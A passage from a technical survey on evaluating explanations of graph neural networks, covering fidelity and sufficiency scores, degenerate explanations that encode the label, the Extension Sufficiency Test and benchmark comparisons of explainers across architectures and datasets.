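| EGS | Several new classifiers per explainer | Labelled training graphs from different groups and a trainable architecture | Does the explanation mark patterns that still predict the label after a shift? |

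GInX-Eval is practical on small datasets. Fine-tuning a GIN once took 24 seconds on BA-2motifs and 225 seconds on graphs of handwritten digits. Testing one explainer with ten removal levels and five random seeds therefore takes about 20 minutes on the first dataset and three hours on the second. The experimenter must also explain every training graph, which can be slow with search-based methods such as SubgraphX. Amara and colleagues suggest that the method also works for models available only through an online interface, but only if the provider offers fine-tuning.

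F-Fidelity saves time when there are many explainers. Zheng and colleagues measured a total of 4,026 seconds for F-Fidelity and 7,378 for ROAR with two explainers on Tiny-ImageNet. The F-Fidelity total includes a single fine-tuning of 2,925 seconds. Each further explainer would add only about 550 seconds with F-Fidelity, compared with about 3,700 with ROAR.

In Fang and colleagues' experiments, SimOAR took 0.65 to 1.03 milliseconds per graph, OAR took 1.16 to 1.78, and the ordinary keep-only score took at most 0.15. Training the VGAE can take up most of OAR's total time, and it took 93.7% on the 70,000 digit graphs. EGS requires much more computation. In Zhang and colleagues' design, each explainer needs 20 guided classifiers for every combination of dataset, property and architecture.

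SimOAR has an advantage as a test of faithfulness because it uses the original classifier. In the example where every mutagenic molecule has both NO₂ and chlorine, it would favour the correct explanation, NO₂, over chlorine, because changing the graph outside the chlorine would sometimes break the NO₂ group. It would score an explanation containing both features as highly as NO₂ alone, so it needs a size limit and a separate removal score. If deleting a few random edges greatly reduces accuracy, the original classifier's outputs on perturbed graphs may be unreliable. F-Fidelity's fine-tuned copy is then a reasonable second test, provided the experimenter also reports how often the copy and the original agree on whole graphs.

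## Explanations that score well without explaining the model

If a molecule has two NO₂ groups and either is enough for a classifier to call it mutagenic, one group alone is a sufficient explanation but not a necessary one. The table shows the scores for an idealised classifier that outputs 1 for graphs with a complete NO₂ group and 0 for all others.

| Explanation | Fid− (lower is better) | Fid+ (higher is better) |
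|---|---|---|
| One group | 0 | 0 |
| Both groups | 0 | 1 |
| One bond from each group | 1 | 1 |
| The whole molecule | 0 | 1 |

An incomplete explanation can get the maximum on either score. One group alone scores as high on Fid− as both groups, and one bond from each group together score as high on Fid+ as both complete groups. An experimenter therefore has to consider the two scores together, and also needs a size limit to rule out the whole molecule as an explanation.

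*Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) combines the two properties in one number. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the share of explanations that preserve the predicted class on their own, and the probability of necessity (PN) is the share whose removal changes it. The combined number is their harmonic mean, which has the same form as the characterization score with equal weights. When either of two groups is enough for the prediction, the mean is 0 if every explanation contains only one group and 1 if every explanation contains both. A one-group explanation can still be correct when the score is 0, but a chemist can learn from it only what is enough to trigger the prediction, not what they would have to change to reverse it.

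Redundant evidence can also make a correct explanation look wrong when it is compared with a ground truth. This happens if an annotator has marked only one of two NO₂ groups and the explainer finds the other. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) credits Faber and colleagues with identifying this pitfall. It avoids the comparison and relies on the classifier's output instead.

"Redundancy" can also mean superfluous parts of an explanation. In *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) blame these parts for a different problem, inconsistent explanations from networks that differ only in their random seed.

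### Why faithfulness scores are not interchangeable

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, write the existing scores in a common form. Each score changes part of the graph, runs the classifier and averages the effect on its output:

$$\mathrm{Suf}(S)=\mathbb{E}_{G'\sim p_S}\,d\big(f(G),f(G')\big),\qquad \mathrm{Nec}(S)=\mathbb{E}_{G'\sim p_C}\,d\big(f(G),f(G')\big).$$

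The distribution $p_S$ generates graphs that keep the explanation $S$ and change the rest, while $p_C$ generates graphs that keep the rest and change the explanation. The function $d$ measures the difference between two outputs. The scores differ in what they change and in how they measure the effect:

| Sufficiency score | Necessity score | Change to the graph | Effect measured |
|---|---|---|---|
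| Unfaithfulness | None | Zero the node features | Divergence between the class probabilities |
| Fid− | Fid+ | Zero the node features and delete the edges | Change in the probability of the predicted class |
| Randomised Fid− | Randomised Fid+ | Delete a random subset of edges | Change in the probability of the predicted class |
| PS | PN | Multiply nodes and edges by their relevance scores | Whether the predicted class changes |

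Azzolin and colleagues prove that, for some classifiers and graphs, an explanation's score can go from best to worst depending on which changes to the graph are permitted. Suppose a classifier detects chlorine atoms and ignores bonds, and an explainer returns an irrelevant carbon atom. Deleting bonds never affects the output, so the carbon atom scores as perfectly sufficient when only bonds are deleted, but it gets the worst possible score when all the other atoms are deleted.

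Their experiment is less conclusive than the proof. It uses three self-explaining networks, in which an extractor selects an explanation subgraph and a second network predicts the class from it. The table gives sufficiency on the synthetic dataset Motif2, rescaled so that higher is better. The ± values show the spread over five training runs.

| Test graphs | Network | Swap the rest with another graph's and delete edges | Delete edges only |
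|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to training | LECI | 81 ± 3 | 82 ± 3 |
| Similar to training | GSAT | 78 ± 1 | 84 ± 2 |
| Similar to training | CIGA | 65 ± 7 | 73 ± 6 |
| Shifted | LECI | 83 ± 6 | 88 ± 6 |
| Shifted | GSAT | 76 ± 2 | 79 ± 3 |
| Shifted | CIGA | 85 ± 9 | 86 ± 3 |

The network that scores best changes with the type of removal on both sets of test graphs, but the leads are only two or three points, and some scores vary by more than that between training runs. The differences Di Mauro and colleagues found between edge deletion and message suppression are better evidence that the type of removal matters.

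### Scores that reward uninformative explanations

Azzolin and colleagues also prove that Fid+, PN and randomised Fid+ are unaffected by irrelevant edges in an explanation. Their example is a chain of nodes $u_1\leftarrow u_2\leftarrow\dots\leftarrow u_n$ and a one-layer network that predicts a label for $u_1$. Only the edge from $u_2$ can affect the prediction. Removing that edge leaves $u_1$ with the same information as removing the whole chain, so Fid+ gives the same score to the one-edge explanation and the whole-chain explanation.

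They propose deleting a fixed number $b$ of edges from the explanation. If the explanation has $s$ edges, of which $r$ are relevant, the chance of deleting at least one relevant edge is

$$1-\binom{s-r}{b}\Big/\binom{s}{b}.$$

For a house motif with six relevant edges and $b=2$, this chance falls as the explanation grows:

| Edges in the explanation | Chance of hitting the house, two deletions | Chance of hitting the house, each edge deleted with probability 0.1 |
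|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.47 |
| 12 | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| 24 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

The number of deletions must not depend on the size of the individual graph. Suppose an explanation has two edges, one of them relevant, and the test deletes a number of explanation edges equal to 10% of the edges in the graph. In a graph with 10 edges, the test deletes one explanation edge, which is the relevant one half the time. In a graph with 20 edges, it deletes both. Azzolin and colleagues therefore base $b$ on the average graph size in the dataset.

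In a test on GSAT's explanations for Motif2, enlarging the explanations from the top 30% of the ranking to the top 90% lowered the fixed-number score from 54 to 34 but raised randomised Fid+ from 18 to 21. The penalty is weaker when $b$ is large. With $b=7$, the test is certain to remove an edge of the house unless the explanation contains at least seven irrelevant edges.

Even a random subgraph can score well if many different subgraphs lead the classifier to the same prediction. In *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) compared the explanations of self-explaining networks with random subgraphs of the same size. On MUTAG, one network's explanations had a perfect unfaithfulness score of 0.00, but so did the random subgraphs. On BA-2motifs, another network's explanations had a Fid+ of 0.01, against 0.50 for random subgraphs. They conclude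 that a faithfulness score is hard to interpret without a random baseline.

### The smallest subgraph that preserves the prediction

One way to avoid padding is to look for the smallest subgraph that gives the same prediction on its own. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, prove that such a minimal explanation can have zero faithfulness. Their example is a classifier that outputs 1 if a graph has at least one edge. In a triangle, any single edge is a minimal explanation. It is perfectly sufficient, but its necessity is zero because the classifier still outputs 1 for the two remaining edges. Faithfulness is also zero, since they define it as the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity.

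This is the simplest form of the problem of the two NO₂ groups. Two further results use prime implicants to describe the problem in general. A prime implicant is a minimal subgraph that fixes the prediction no matter how much of the rest of the graph is present. In the molecule, each NO₂ group is a prime implicant.

- An explanation has the maximum sufficiency score exactly when it contains at least one prime implicant.
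- It has a necessity score above zero exactly when it overlaps with every prime implicant.

One NO₂ group meets the first condition but not the second. One bond from each group meets the second but not the first.

Minimal explanations can also be the same for different classifiers. Suppose a second classifier outputs 1 if a graph has no isolated nodes. For any graph that both classifiers label 1, the minimal explanations are again the single edges. Prime implicants distinguish the two classifiers. In a triangle, one edge guarantees that the graph has an edge, but it takes two edges to guarantee that none of the three nodes is isolated.

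The explanation for the opposite class can be even stranger. In a graph of three nodes with one edge, the second classifier outputs 0 because the third node is isolated. But each of the three nodes is isolated when shown alone, so all three are equally valid minimal explanations.

Azzolin and colleagues prove that these problems do not arise for a classifier that only checks whether a motif is present. For a graph that contains the motif, every minimal explanation is also a prime implicant. Datasets with planted motifs are therefore poorly suited to exposing this weakness.

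### Explanations that act as a code

In the examples so far, the explanation contained at least some of the evidence. In *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) study explanations that may contain none of it. They call an explanation degenerate if it reveals the predicted class but is unrelated to how the network inferred that class.

Their main example is a synthetic dataset called RBGV. Each graph has red and blue nodes connected at random, plus one green and one violet node with no edges. The label is 1 if blue nodes outnumber red ones and 0 otherwise. Every graph has the same green and violet nodes, so these two nodes contain no information about the label.

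A self-explaining network can still solve the task perfectly by using these two nodes as a code. Its extractor counts the red and blue nodes, then selects the green node for label 0 or the violet node for label 1. The second network only maps green to 0 and violet to 1. A user would see an accurate network that appears to base its decisions on green and violet nodes.

Azzolin and colleagues prove that such a solution can be optimal for five common designs of self-explaining networks. These networks are trained to be accurate while keeping their explanations small or selective, and a one-node code meets both goals. The code is arbitrary, so another network could be equally accurate with green and violet swapped.

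The usual tests often accept these explanations. For each test, the experimenter runs the whole network again, including the extractor:

| Test | Green node, label 0 | Violet node, label 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the explanation (Fid−) | Passes, because a tie of 0 red and 0 blue gives label 0 | Fails, because the tie no longer gives label 1 |
| Remove the explanation (Fid+) | Passes, because the second network loses its code | Passes for the same reason |
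| Delete random edges elsewhere (randomised Fid−) | Passes, because edges do not affect the count | Passes for the same reason |
| Delete random nodes elsewhere | Fails if blue nodes come to outnumber red ones | Fails if blue nodes no longer outnumber red ones |

The green node passes both Fid− and Fid+, so reading the two scores together does not help here. Fid+ is especially misleading because the second network does need the green node. The explanation does not show how the extractor selected that node.

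### A benchmark of explanations known to be wrong

Earlier evaluations compared faithfulness scores with planted motifs or with explanations that researchers had damaged step by step. Azzolin and colleagues instead test whether a score rejects explanations already known to be wrong. Developers can train self-explaining networks to give degenerate explanations, usually with little or no loss of accuracy.

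The benchmark uses three network designs on four datasets, with five random seeds each. The explanations consist of

- green or violet nodes in RBGV,
- background regions in graphs of handwritten digits,
- carbon or hydrogen atoms in MUTAG (here the larger dataset of 4,337 molecules),
- a comma or full stop in SST2P, a version of the sentiment dataset in which every sentence has one of each as isolated nodes.

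To put all scores on one scale, Azzolin and colleagues compute a rejection ratio. For a sufficiency score, it is the share of explanations for which at least one permitted change alters the prediction:

$$\mathrm{RejRatio}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{G'}\ \mathbb{1}\big[\hat y(G_i)\neq\hat y(G')\big].$$

Here $G'$ ranges over up to 50 changed versions of $G_i$. A highly uncertain output, such as a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, also counts as a changed prediction. For a necessity score, the test rejects an explanation if at least one change to it leaves the prediction the same.

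All explanations in the benchmark are wrong, so the ideal ratio is 100%. The table gives the range across the three network designs. The swap score replaces the rest of the graph with the rest of another graph that has the same label. EST is the paper's new score.

| Dataset | Fid− | Fid+ | Randomised Fid− | Swap score | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV | 12–32% | 15–27% | 0–11% | 0–3% | 48–49% |
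| Digits | 65–93% | 38–58% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| MUTAG | 21–70% | 4–5% | 70–75% | 99% | 94–97% |
| SST2P | 8–51% | 9–44% | 4–14% | 7–14% | 49–62% |

Fid+ accepts almost every wrong explanation on MUTAG, as we would expect if removing the explanation deprives the second network of its code. The swap score fails on RBGV because the replacement comes from a graph with the same label, so the majority colour stays the same. Randomised Fid− deletes only edges, which do not affect the RBGV label and may matter little for the sentiment of a sentence.

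The comparison is harder to interpret because the paper says its randomised Fid− removes each edge outside the explanation with a probability of 0.9, while Zheng and colleagues recommend keeping each edge with that probability. If the code matches the description, the 70–75% on MUTAG comes from a much harsher test than the one Zheng and colleagues proposed.

The rejection rule is also too strict for randomised Fid+, which rejected 61–65% of the MUTAG explanations. A test that deletes each of six edges with probability 0.1 deletes none of them 53% of the time. At least one of 50 such tests would almost certainly leave the graph unchanged, so the rule would reject even a correct explanation.

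### The Extension Sufficiency Test

EST, short for "Extension Sufficiency Test", allows nodes and edges to disappear in any combination, as long as the explanation stays intact. It takes the largest change in the output instead of the average:

$$\mathrm{EST}(S,G)=\max_{S\subseteq G'\subseteq G} d\big(f(G),f(G')\big).$$

A lower value is better. The pruning test also runs the classifier on graphs that contain the explanation, but it follows only one sequence of removals, while EST covers every possible sequence. SimOAR is another sufficiency score that perturbs the rest of the graph, but it changes only edges and averages the results.

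The number of possible graphs is far too large to check, so Azzolin and colleagues use random samples:

1. Keep all nodes of the explanation and each other node with a probability of 0.5.
2. Among the remaining edges, keep those of the explanation and each other edge with a probability of 0.5.
3. Run the network on the result and record the change in its output.
4. Repeat this up to the chosen budget, 50 times in the benchmark, and return the largest change.

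If EST could check every graph, it would reject both the green and the violet node. For instance, adding the violet node and one blue node to the green node gives a graph in which blue outnumbers red one to zero. Random sampling rarely produces such a small graph. The table gives the chance that sampling produces a blue majority from a graph with 100 red and blue nodes, most of them red, assuming the network counts correctly.

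| Red and blue nodes | Chance per sample | Chance in 50 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 55 and 45 | 14% | Over 99% |
| 60 and 40 | 1.8% | 59% |
| 70 and 30 | 0.002% | 0.1% |

EST therefore tends to detect the code when the count is close and miss it when one colour clearly dominates, which probably explains much of the 48–49% on RBGV. For one network design, a larger budget raised the ratio to about 65%, while other scores stayed at about 17% or did not improve. Choosing better samples would probably help more. Fid− tests the explanation alone. That graph would expose every violet node in one run, but the chance of drawing it at random halves with each additional node in the graph.

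A high rejection ratio is useful only if the score also accepts good explanations. To check this, Azzolin and colleagues used networks whose explanations contain all the relevant information. In RBGV, these explanations consist of all the red nodes for label 0 and all the blue nodes for label 1. If a graph has three red and two blue nodes, keeping the red ones ensures that blue can't gain a majority.

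EST rejected about 1% of these explanations on RBGV and 1–7% on the digits, while the swap score rejected 76–93% on RBGV and 35–86% on the digits. EST's high ratios on the digits and MUTAG are therefore not evidence that it detects wrong explanations.

The check did not include MUTAG, where false alarms are a greater concern. An edge between two atoms outside the explanation has only a 1/8 chance of being kept in a sample, so most samples are fragments of molecules. A network may change its prediction because a fragment is unlike its training data, and because EST takes the maximum, one such fragment is enough to reject an explanation. EST's 94–97% on MUTAG may therefore include rejections unrelated to the explanation's quality. Azzolin and colleagues accept this risk because they would rather reject some faithful explanations than approve misleading ones.

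EST measures only sufficiency, so it cannot detect unnecessary parts of an explanation. An explanation that includes the whole graph always gets a perfect score. An explanation that includes only one of a molecule's two NO₂ groups also gets a perfect score if the classifier handles partial molecules correctly.

### A plausible explanation can hide what the network uses

The explanations in the benchmark look absurd, which could make a user suspicious. Azzolin and colleagues also examined two networks whose explanations look right. They added coloured patches to two corners of each digit image, with a different colour for each digit. The explanations marked the digit and its immediate surroundings, and matched the expected regions almost perfectly.

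Both networks classified nearly all the original images correctly. When the researchers swapped the colours for those of other digits, accuracy fell to 0.1% for one network and 3.4% for the other. When they blacked out the digit and kept the patches, accuracy fell to about 9%. So the networks relied on both the digit and the colour, but their explanations showed only the digit. If the colour stood for a protected attribute such as ethnicity, a reader of the explanation would not see that the network had used it.

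For the first network, EST and Fid− each rejected 51% of these explanations, and randomised Fid− rejected none. For the second, EST rejected 54%, Fid− rejected 45%, and randomised Fid− rejected 16%.

### How often degenerate explanations arise without intent

Azzolin and colleagues then trained the same three designs in the ordinary way on the four datasets. Ten of the 12 combinations were accurate enough to analyse. EST rejected about half or more of the explanations in seven of those ten.

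| Dataset | GSAT | DIR | SMGNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV | 59% | 70% | 87% |
| Digits | 2% | Not analysed | 99.5% |
| MUTAG | 65% | Not analysed | 75% |
| SST2P | 0% | 50% | 4% |

These ratios do not count degenerate explanations directly. In one run on RBGV, GSAT usually selected one red node for label 0 and one blue node for label 1. Each node is relevant but far from sufficient, because the label depends on the whole count. EST rejected 59% of these explanations, while Fid− rejected under 1%.

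The researchers found clearer cases by inspecting individual runs. On RBGV, DIR selected the violet node for one class, and SMGNN selected the green and violet nodes. SMGNN marked background regions on the digits, and DIR often marked commas and full stops in sentences. On MUTAG, two designs mostly highlighted individual atoms, such as carbon, that carry little information about the label. The MUTAG cases are harder to judge because nobody knows exactly which patterns determine mutagenicity.

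A low ratio can be misleading too. GSAT scored 0% on SST2P because it returned the entire sentence. SMGNN's 4% is more encouraging, since SMGNN highlighted words with emotional content.

The experiment shows that degenerate explanations can emerge by accident, but not how common they are. Azzolin and colleagues chose settings that favoured small explanations. On RBGV, for example, they set DIR to select 1% of the nodes instead of their usual 50%.

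### What carries over to attributions for ordinary classifiers

A post-hoc attribution explains an ordinary classifier after training. The classifier never receives the explanation, so it cannot use the explanation as a code. The proof that degenerate explanations can be optimal does not apply to such a classifier, and the benchmark's rejection ratios do not estimate how often a score would fail on post-hoc attributions.

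Suppose an ordinary GNN counts red and blue nodes and labels a tie as 0. The green node alone preserves a prediction of 0, so an explainer that searches for the smallest sufficient subgraph could return it. But removing the green node from the full graph doesn't change the output, so Fid+ is 0. For an ordinary classifier, checking Fid+ as well as Fid− therefore shows that this explanation is poor.

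The results on padding and minimal explanations do apply to post-hoc explanations, because their proofs do not require the classifier to select its own explanation. An experimenter can also compute EST for them, since EST needs only the classifier's outputs. The concern about unfamiliar fragments applies there too.

The explainer can also introduce a code. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives the example of an explainer for medical diagnoses that marks the patient's height when pneumonia is likely and their hair colour when a cold is likely. Neither feature is informative, but anyone who knows the rule can read the diagnosis from the choice of feature. The classifier under study would not benefit from this code, but a new model trained on the explanations could learn it.

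Puli and colleagues prove that ROAR, the remove-and-retrain test, can give a perfect score to an explanation that hides relevant information. In a version of their example for molecules, a marker atom determines which of two chemical groups affects the label. The explainer highlights the group that matters in each molecule but never the marker. Without that group, the marker and the other group carry no information about the label, so a retrained model does no better than chance. The explanation therefore gets a perfect ROAR score despite omitting the marker. A sufficiency test on the original classifier could detect the omission, because removing the marker may switch the classifier to the other group and change its prediction.

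Azzolin, Longa and colleagues call an explanation strictly faithful if no change outside it affects the output and every change inside it does. They prove that, for ordinary GNNs that always distinguish different inputs, the only strictly faithful explanation of a graph's label is the whole graph. In such a network, deleting any atom shifts the predicted probability at least slightly. An explanation can be smaller only if the user decides that some effects are too small to count, for example by ignoring changes that leave the predicted class the same.

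## Comparing explainers with deletion scores

Researchers use deletion scores mostly to compare explainers, but a comparison can be unfair even if every score is correct. An explainer may search directly for explanations that score well on the test, return larger explanations than the other explainers, or do well on only one network or class.

### Explainers that optimise the test

GNNExplainer and PGExplainer look for edges that preserve the original prediction, which is close to minimising Fid−. RG-Explainer, which builds a subgraph step by step with reinforcement learning, has the same goal. SubgraphX looks for the subgraph $S$ with the highest Shapley value. If the rest of the graph is a set $R$ of $m$ nodes, this value is

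$$\varphi(S)=\sum_{P\subseteq R}\frac{|P|!\,(m-|P|)!}{(m+1)!}\,\big(f(P\cup S)-f(P)\big).$$

When $P$ contains all of $R$, the difference on the right is $f(G)-f(G\setminus S)$, which is Fid+. When $P$ is empty, it is $f(S)-f(\varnothing)$, which rises as Fid− falls. These two terms have the largest weights in the sum, $1/(m+1)$ each, so the quantity SubgraphX optimizes is related to both fidelity scores.

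This is legitimate if the score defines what the user wants. A chemist may ask for the ten bonds that best preserve a prediction. Fid− at ten bonds then measures how well each explainer solves that problem, and a method that searches directly for those bonds should win.

Fid+ can mislead when an experimenter uses it as evidence that one explainer describes the model better than another. In the four-node graph from earlier sections, A and B together add 3 to the output and C adds 1. An explainer that tries every pair of nodes and keeps the one with the highest Fid+ returns A and C, or B and C, with a Fid+ of 4, the highest score any explainer can get with two nodes. But A and B, with a Fid+ of 3, produce most of the output.

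A search can also exploit the classifier's odd responses to unfamiliar fragments. For example, Wu and colleagues' classifier gave a less informative subgraph a higher probability than the house motif alone. An explainer that maximised this probability would choose that subgraph over the motif and would get a better Fid− score for it.

An explainer that optimises a quantity related to Fid− won't necessarily score better on it. GNNExplainer, for example, had a much worse Fid− than plain gradients for the GCN in Rathee and colleagues' benchmark.

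An experimenter can reduce the circularity by testing necessity as well as sufficiency, or by replacing removed information in a different way than the explainers do. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* uses a different replacement. Its explainer attributes the logit relative to a graph with zero features. Its test shuffles the features of the masked nodes within the graph and averages the predicted probability over ten shuffles. Shuffling features, like replacing them with their average, has no effect on BA-2motifs.

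### How much rankings depend on the architecture

Longa and colleagues tested twelve explainers, counting the node and edge versions of plain gradients and of integrated gradients separately. They used eight architectures and six synthetic datasets, four of them for graph classification:

- In Grid, the classifier must detect a 3-by-3 grid attached to a random graph.
- In Grid-House, it must distinguish graphs with both a grid and a house from graphs with only one of them.
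- In Stars, it must count star-shaped structures.
- In House-Color, it must detect whether a house is entirely blue or entirely green.

Their fidelity score is the harmonic mean of necessity and sufficiency, as is the characterization score with equal weights. The table shows which explainer did best on average across architectures and which architectures were easiest and hardest to explain.

| Dataset | Best explainer, fidelity | Best explainer, plausibility | Easiest architecture, fidelity | Hardest architecture, fidelity |
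|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | RG-Explainer | SubgraphX | GCN | GIN |
| Grid-House | SubgraphX | PGExplainer | GCN | GIN |
| Stars | GNNExplainer | Gradients on edges | GraphConv | MinCutPool |
| House-Color | SubgraphX | SubgraphX | GCN | GIN |
| All four | SubgraphX | SubgraphX | GCN | GIN |

Three different explainers lead on fidelity across the four datasets, so a result on one dataset doesn't reliably predict the result on another. Fidelity also depends on the architecture. SubgraphX had the best average fidelity, but the best single pairing of explainer and architecture over all four datasets was integrated gradients on edges with GraphConv, a network that sums neighbours' states.

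The ranking of the architectures also depends on the task. GIN was the hardest to explain in graph classification but had the best fidelity in node classification. Longa and colleagues can't fully explain why GIN did so badly on whole graphs, but they suggest that researchers may have developed and tested most explainers on GCNs.

SubgraphX performed best overall. Its lead on plausibility, which it doesn't optimise, suggests that its lead on fidelity doesn't come only from optimising for fidelity. However, it returns connected subgraphs and the planted motifs are connected, which gives it an advantage it might not have on other data.

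Longa and colleagues explained only networks with a training accuracy of at least 95%. GraphSAGE and the graph attention network did not reach that threshold on three of the four datasets, so all eight architectures can be compared only on House-Color.

The scoring doesn't hold explanation size constant. Longa and colleagues rescale each explanation's scores to between 0 and 1, cut them at 99 thresholds and average the results. Even after rescaling, the size depends on how an explainer spreads its scores. Suppose two explainers rank ten nodes identically, but one spreads its scores evenly from 0 to 1, while the other gives the top node 1 and the rest less than 0.1. At a threshold of 0.5, the first explanation contains five nodes and the second contains one.

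They also discard an explanation if its highest and lowest scores differ by less than 0.001. This removes uninformative explanations, but explainers may then be scored on different graphs, and an explainer that often returns nearly equal scores is not penalized for it.

### Why each class needs its own result

Longa and colleagues rank the explainers using only the best-explained class for each pair of explainer and network. This hides some of their most useful findings.

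On Grid-House, explanations with high plausibility also had high fidelity for graphs with both motifs, as expected. For graphs with only one motif, explanations with high plausibility had low fidelity. Longa and colleagues attribute this to "lazy" networks, which learn to recognise one class and assign everything else to the other. If a network predicts "only one motif" because it did not find both, marking the motif that is present doesn't explain the prediction.

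The same thing happened on House-Color, where neither class is a natural default. No pairing explained both classes well. A ranking based on the better class would give full credit to an explainer that fails on every graph of the other class.

Stars has a related problem with its ground truth. Longa and colleagues ran their trained networks on one, two, three and four stars without the surrounding random graph. Every network assigned all of these inputs to the class for three or four stars. The planted stars are therefore an insufficient explanation for graphs with one or two, even though the networks classified at least 99% of whole graphs correctly. On those graphs, an explainer that marked exactly the planted stars would score worse on Fid− than one that included enough of the surrounding graph.

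### Separating edges from node features

Nerini and colleagues compared eight explainers on predictions about nodes and edges, using five datasets and two-layer GCNs and graph attention networks. They did not test graph classification. Besides pertinence, which compares an explainer's deletion order with random orders, they measured

- effective compactness, the number of changes needed to alter the prediction, up to 100,
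- stability, the similarity of explanations when the explainer runs again on the same input,
- execution time.

They compute separate scores for edges and node features. They delete edges in the explainer's order, and replace the highest-scoring feature values with values from a typical node or edge that the model assigns to a different class. For regression tasks, the replacement values come from a reference with a sufficiently different predicted value.

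The table gives their averages for node classification. Higher pertinence is better, and so are fewer changes.

| Explainer | Pertinence, features | Pertinence, edges | Changes needed, features | Changes needed, edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | 0.94 | 0.86 | 25.1 | 38.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.94 | 0.87 | 25.5 | 37.0 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.90 | 0.54 | 32.2 | 42.8 |
| LRP | 0.87 | 0.75 | 35.9 | 43.1 |
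| Saliency | 0.61 | 0.68 | 50.3 | 42.1 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.61 | 0.84 | 66.8 | 39.6 |
| Deconvolution | 0.58 | 0.84 | 67.9 | 39.6 |
| GraphMask | 0.52 | 0.43 | 82.6 | 61.4 |

Combining the feature and edge scores would hide large differences between them. GNNExplainer's feature order did almost as well as the best methods, but its edge order barely beat random deletion. Guided backpropagation and deconvolution, two gradient methods that discard negative signals during the backward pass, showed the opposite pattern.

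Nerini and colleagues also looked for undominated explainers, meaning those for which no other method was at least as good on both of two metrics and better on one. Input × gradient and integrated gradients were the strongest on pertinence and compactness in most tasks. On pertinence and execution time, LRP and saliency were also undominated because they are fast. The researchers recommend input × gradient as the default, since integrated gradients took about 100 times as long for little or no improvement.

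The agreement between pertinence and compactness is weaker evidence than it looks because both come from the same sequence of changes. Pertinence covers only the steps until the prediction changes, but an order that lowers the output quickly will tend to do well on both. The differences between the top methods are also small. On the number of edge deletions in node classification, integrated gradients led input × gradient by 1.4, while the published spread for each was more than 22.

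GNNExplainer may score poorly on edges, again, because it optimises sufficiency while the test measures necessity. Nerini and colleagues instead suggest that gradient methods score better because they have access to the model's weights, whereas GNNExplainer relies on random perturbations. That explanation is less likely, because GNNExplainer also uses gradients through the network to tune its mask.

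Nerini and colleagues' benchmark doesn't contradict the success of SubgraphX in Longa and colleagues' study, because it excluded SubgraphX. Explainers had to score both edges and features, handle classification and regression, and have an explicit open-source licence. These criteria also excluded PGExplainer and GNN-LRP. Longa and colleagues, in turn, did not test input × gradient. Integrated gradients did well in both studies, so it is a sensible reference method for a new comparison.

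### Baselines and equal sizes

A random order provides a baseline for a deletion test because it uses no information about the classifier. The score from one random order is too noisy, so experimenters average many. Nerini and colleagues use between 30 and 100 per explanation. They stop early once the average is precise enough or clearly differs from 0.5, which took 35 to 40 orders on average. Stopping because the average clearly differs from 0.5 is fine for deciding whether an explainer beats a random order, but it can leave the estimate too imprecise to compare two good explainers.

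A degree order is a harder baseline to beat than a random order. It ranks nodes by their number of neighbours, or edges by the combined number for their two end nodes, without using the classifier. The bond between an NO₂ group and a carbon ring joins two atoms with three neighbours each, so a degree order puts it ahead of any bond to a hydrogen atom. Deleting well-connected nodes also removes more edges and tends to break the graph into more pieces. An explainer that only finds central parts of the graph could therefore beat a random order but would not clearly beat a degree order.

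The experimenter needs to match explanations by size before comparing their deletion scores. Rankings are easy to match because the experimenter can cut them all at the same number of bonds. If an explainer returns a subgraph without a ranking, as SubgraphX does, the experimenter can count its bonds and take the same number from the top of each ranking.

### Repeating the training and the explanation

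Explanations can vary because of the explainer or the trained network, so an experimenter has to repeat both the training and the explanation. Running an explainer several times on one network measures the explainer's randomness. Training several networks shows whether a result holds beyond one set of weights.

*Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (2026) trains each model 20 times but uses only the run with the highest test accuracy as its benchmark. The explainers are therefore tested on an accurate network, but their ranking might change with a different training run. Di Mauro and colleagues keep all ten training seeds and treat them as independent repetitions. Explaining 50 molecules on one network does not give 50 independent repetitions, because a quirk of that network can affect every explanation.

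Nerini and colleagues' stability score can miss changes in ranking that matter for deletion tests. For edges, it treats each run's scores as a vector, scales both vectors to length 1, and subtracts half the distance between them from 1. Suppose one run gives three edges the scores 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51, and another gives them 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. The order is reversed, but the stability is 0.98. This may help explain why GNNExplainer had an edge stability of at least 0.96 in every task, while Di Mauro and colleagues often found that its rankings were weakly correlated between restarts. For a deletion test, an experimenter should compare the rankings or their final deletion scores across runs.

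The AIM framework of Proszewska and Siddharth treats consistency and robustness as separate criteria. Explanations are consistent if they stay the same under different conditions, such as another random initialisation, and robust if they stay the same after minor changes to nodes or edges. Of the 19 earlier papers Proszewska and Siddharth list, 16 measured sufficiency, but only three measured robustness and two measured consistency. Only two of the 16 that measured sufficiency accounted for distribution shift.

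Consistency across networks and stability under small edits both depend on the classifier as well as the explainer. If one trained network relies on NO₂ and another on chlorine, faithful explanations of the two should differ. An explanation should also change when a small edit removes the evidence the classifier used. Low consistency across networks is therefore a reason to inspect the networks, but if explanations vary across repeated runs on one network, the explainer is at fault.

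### How accurate the classifier must be

Longa and colleagues require high accuracy because they compare explanations with planted motifs, and an inaccurate network may not have learned the motif. Nerini and colleagues argue that accuracy doesn't matter for their metrics, which use only the model's own predictions. Some of their classifiers were only about 60% accurate on one dataset.

An explanation can be faithful to a bad classifier, and it may help a developer find the fault. But a deletion test has little to measure if the classifier gives almost every graph the same output, which is why Di Mauro and colleagues excluded Tox21. Experimenters should therefore check that the predictions vary, and require high accuracy only if the comparison also uses a ground truth or is meant to represent classifiers that people would use.

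### A worked protocol for a molecular classifier

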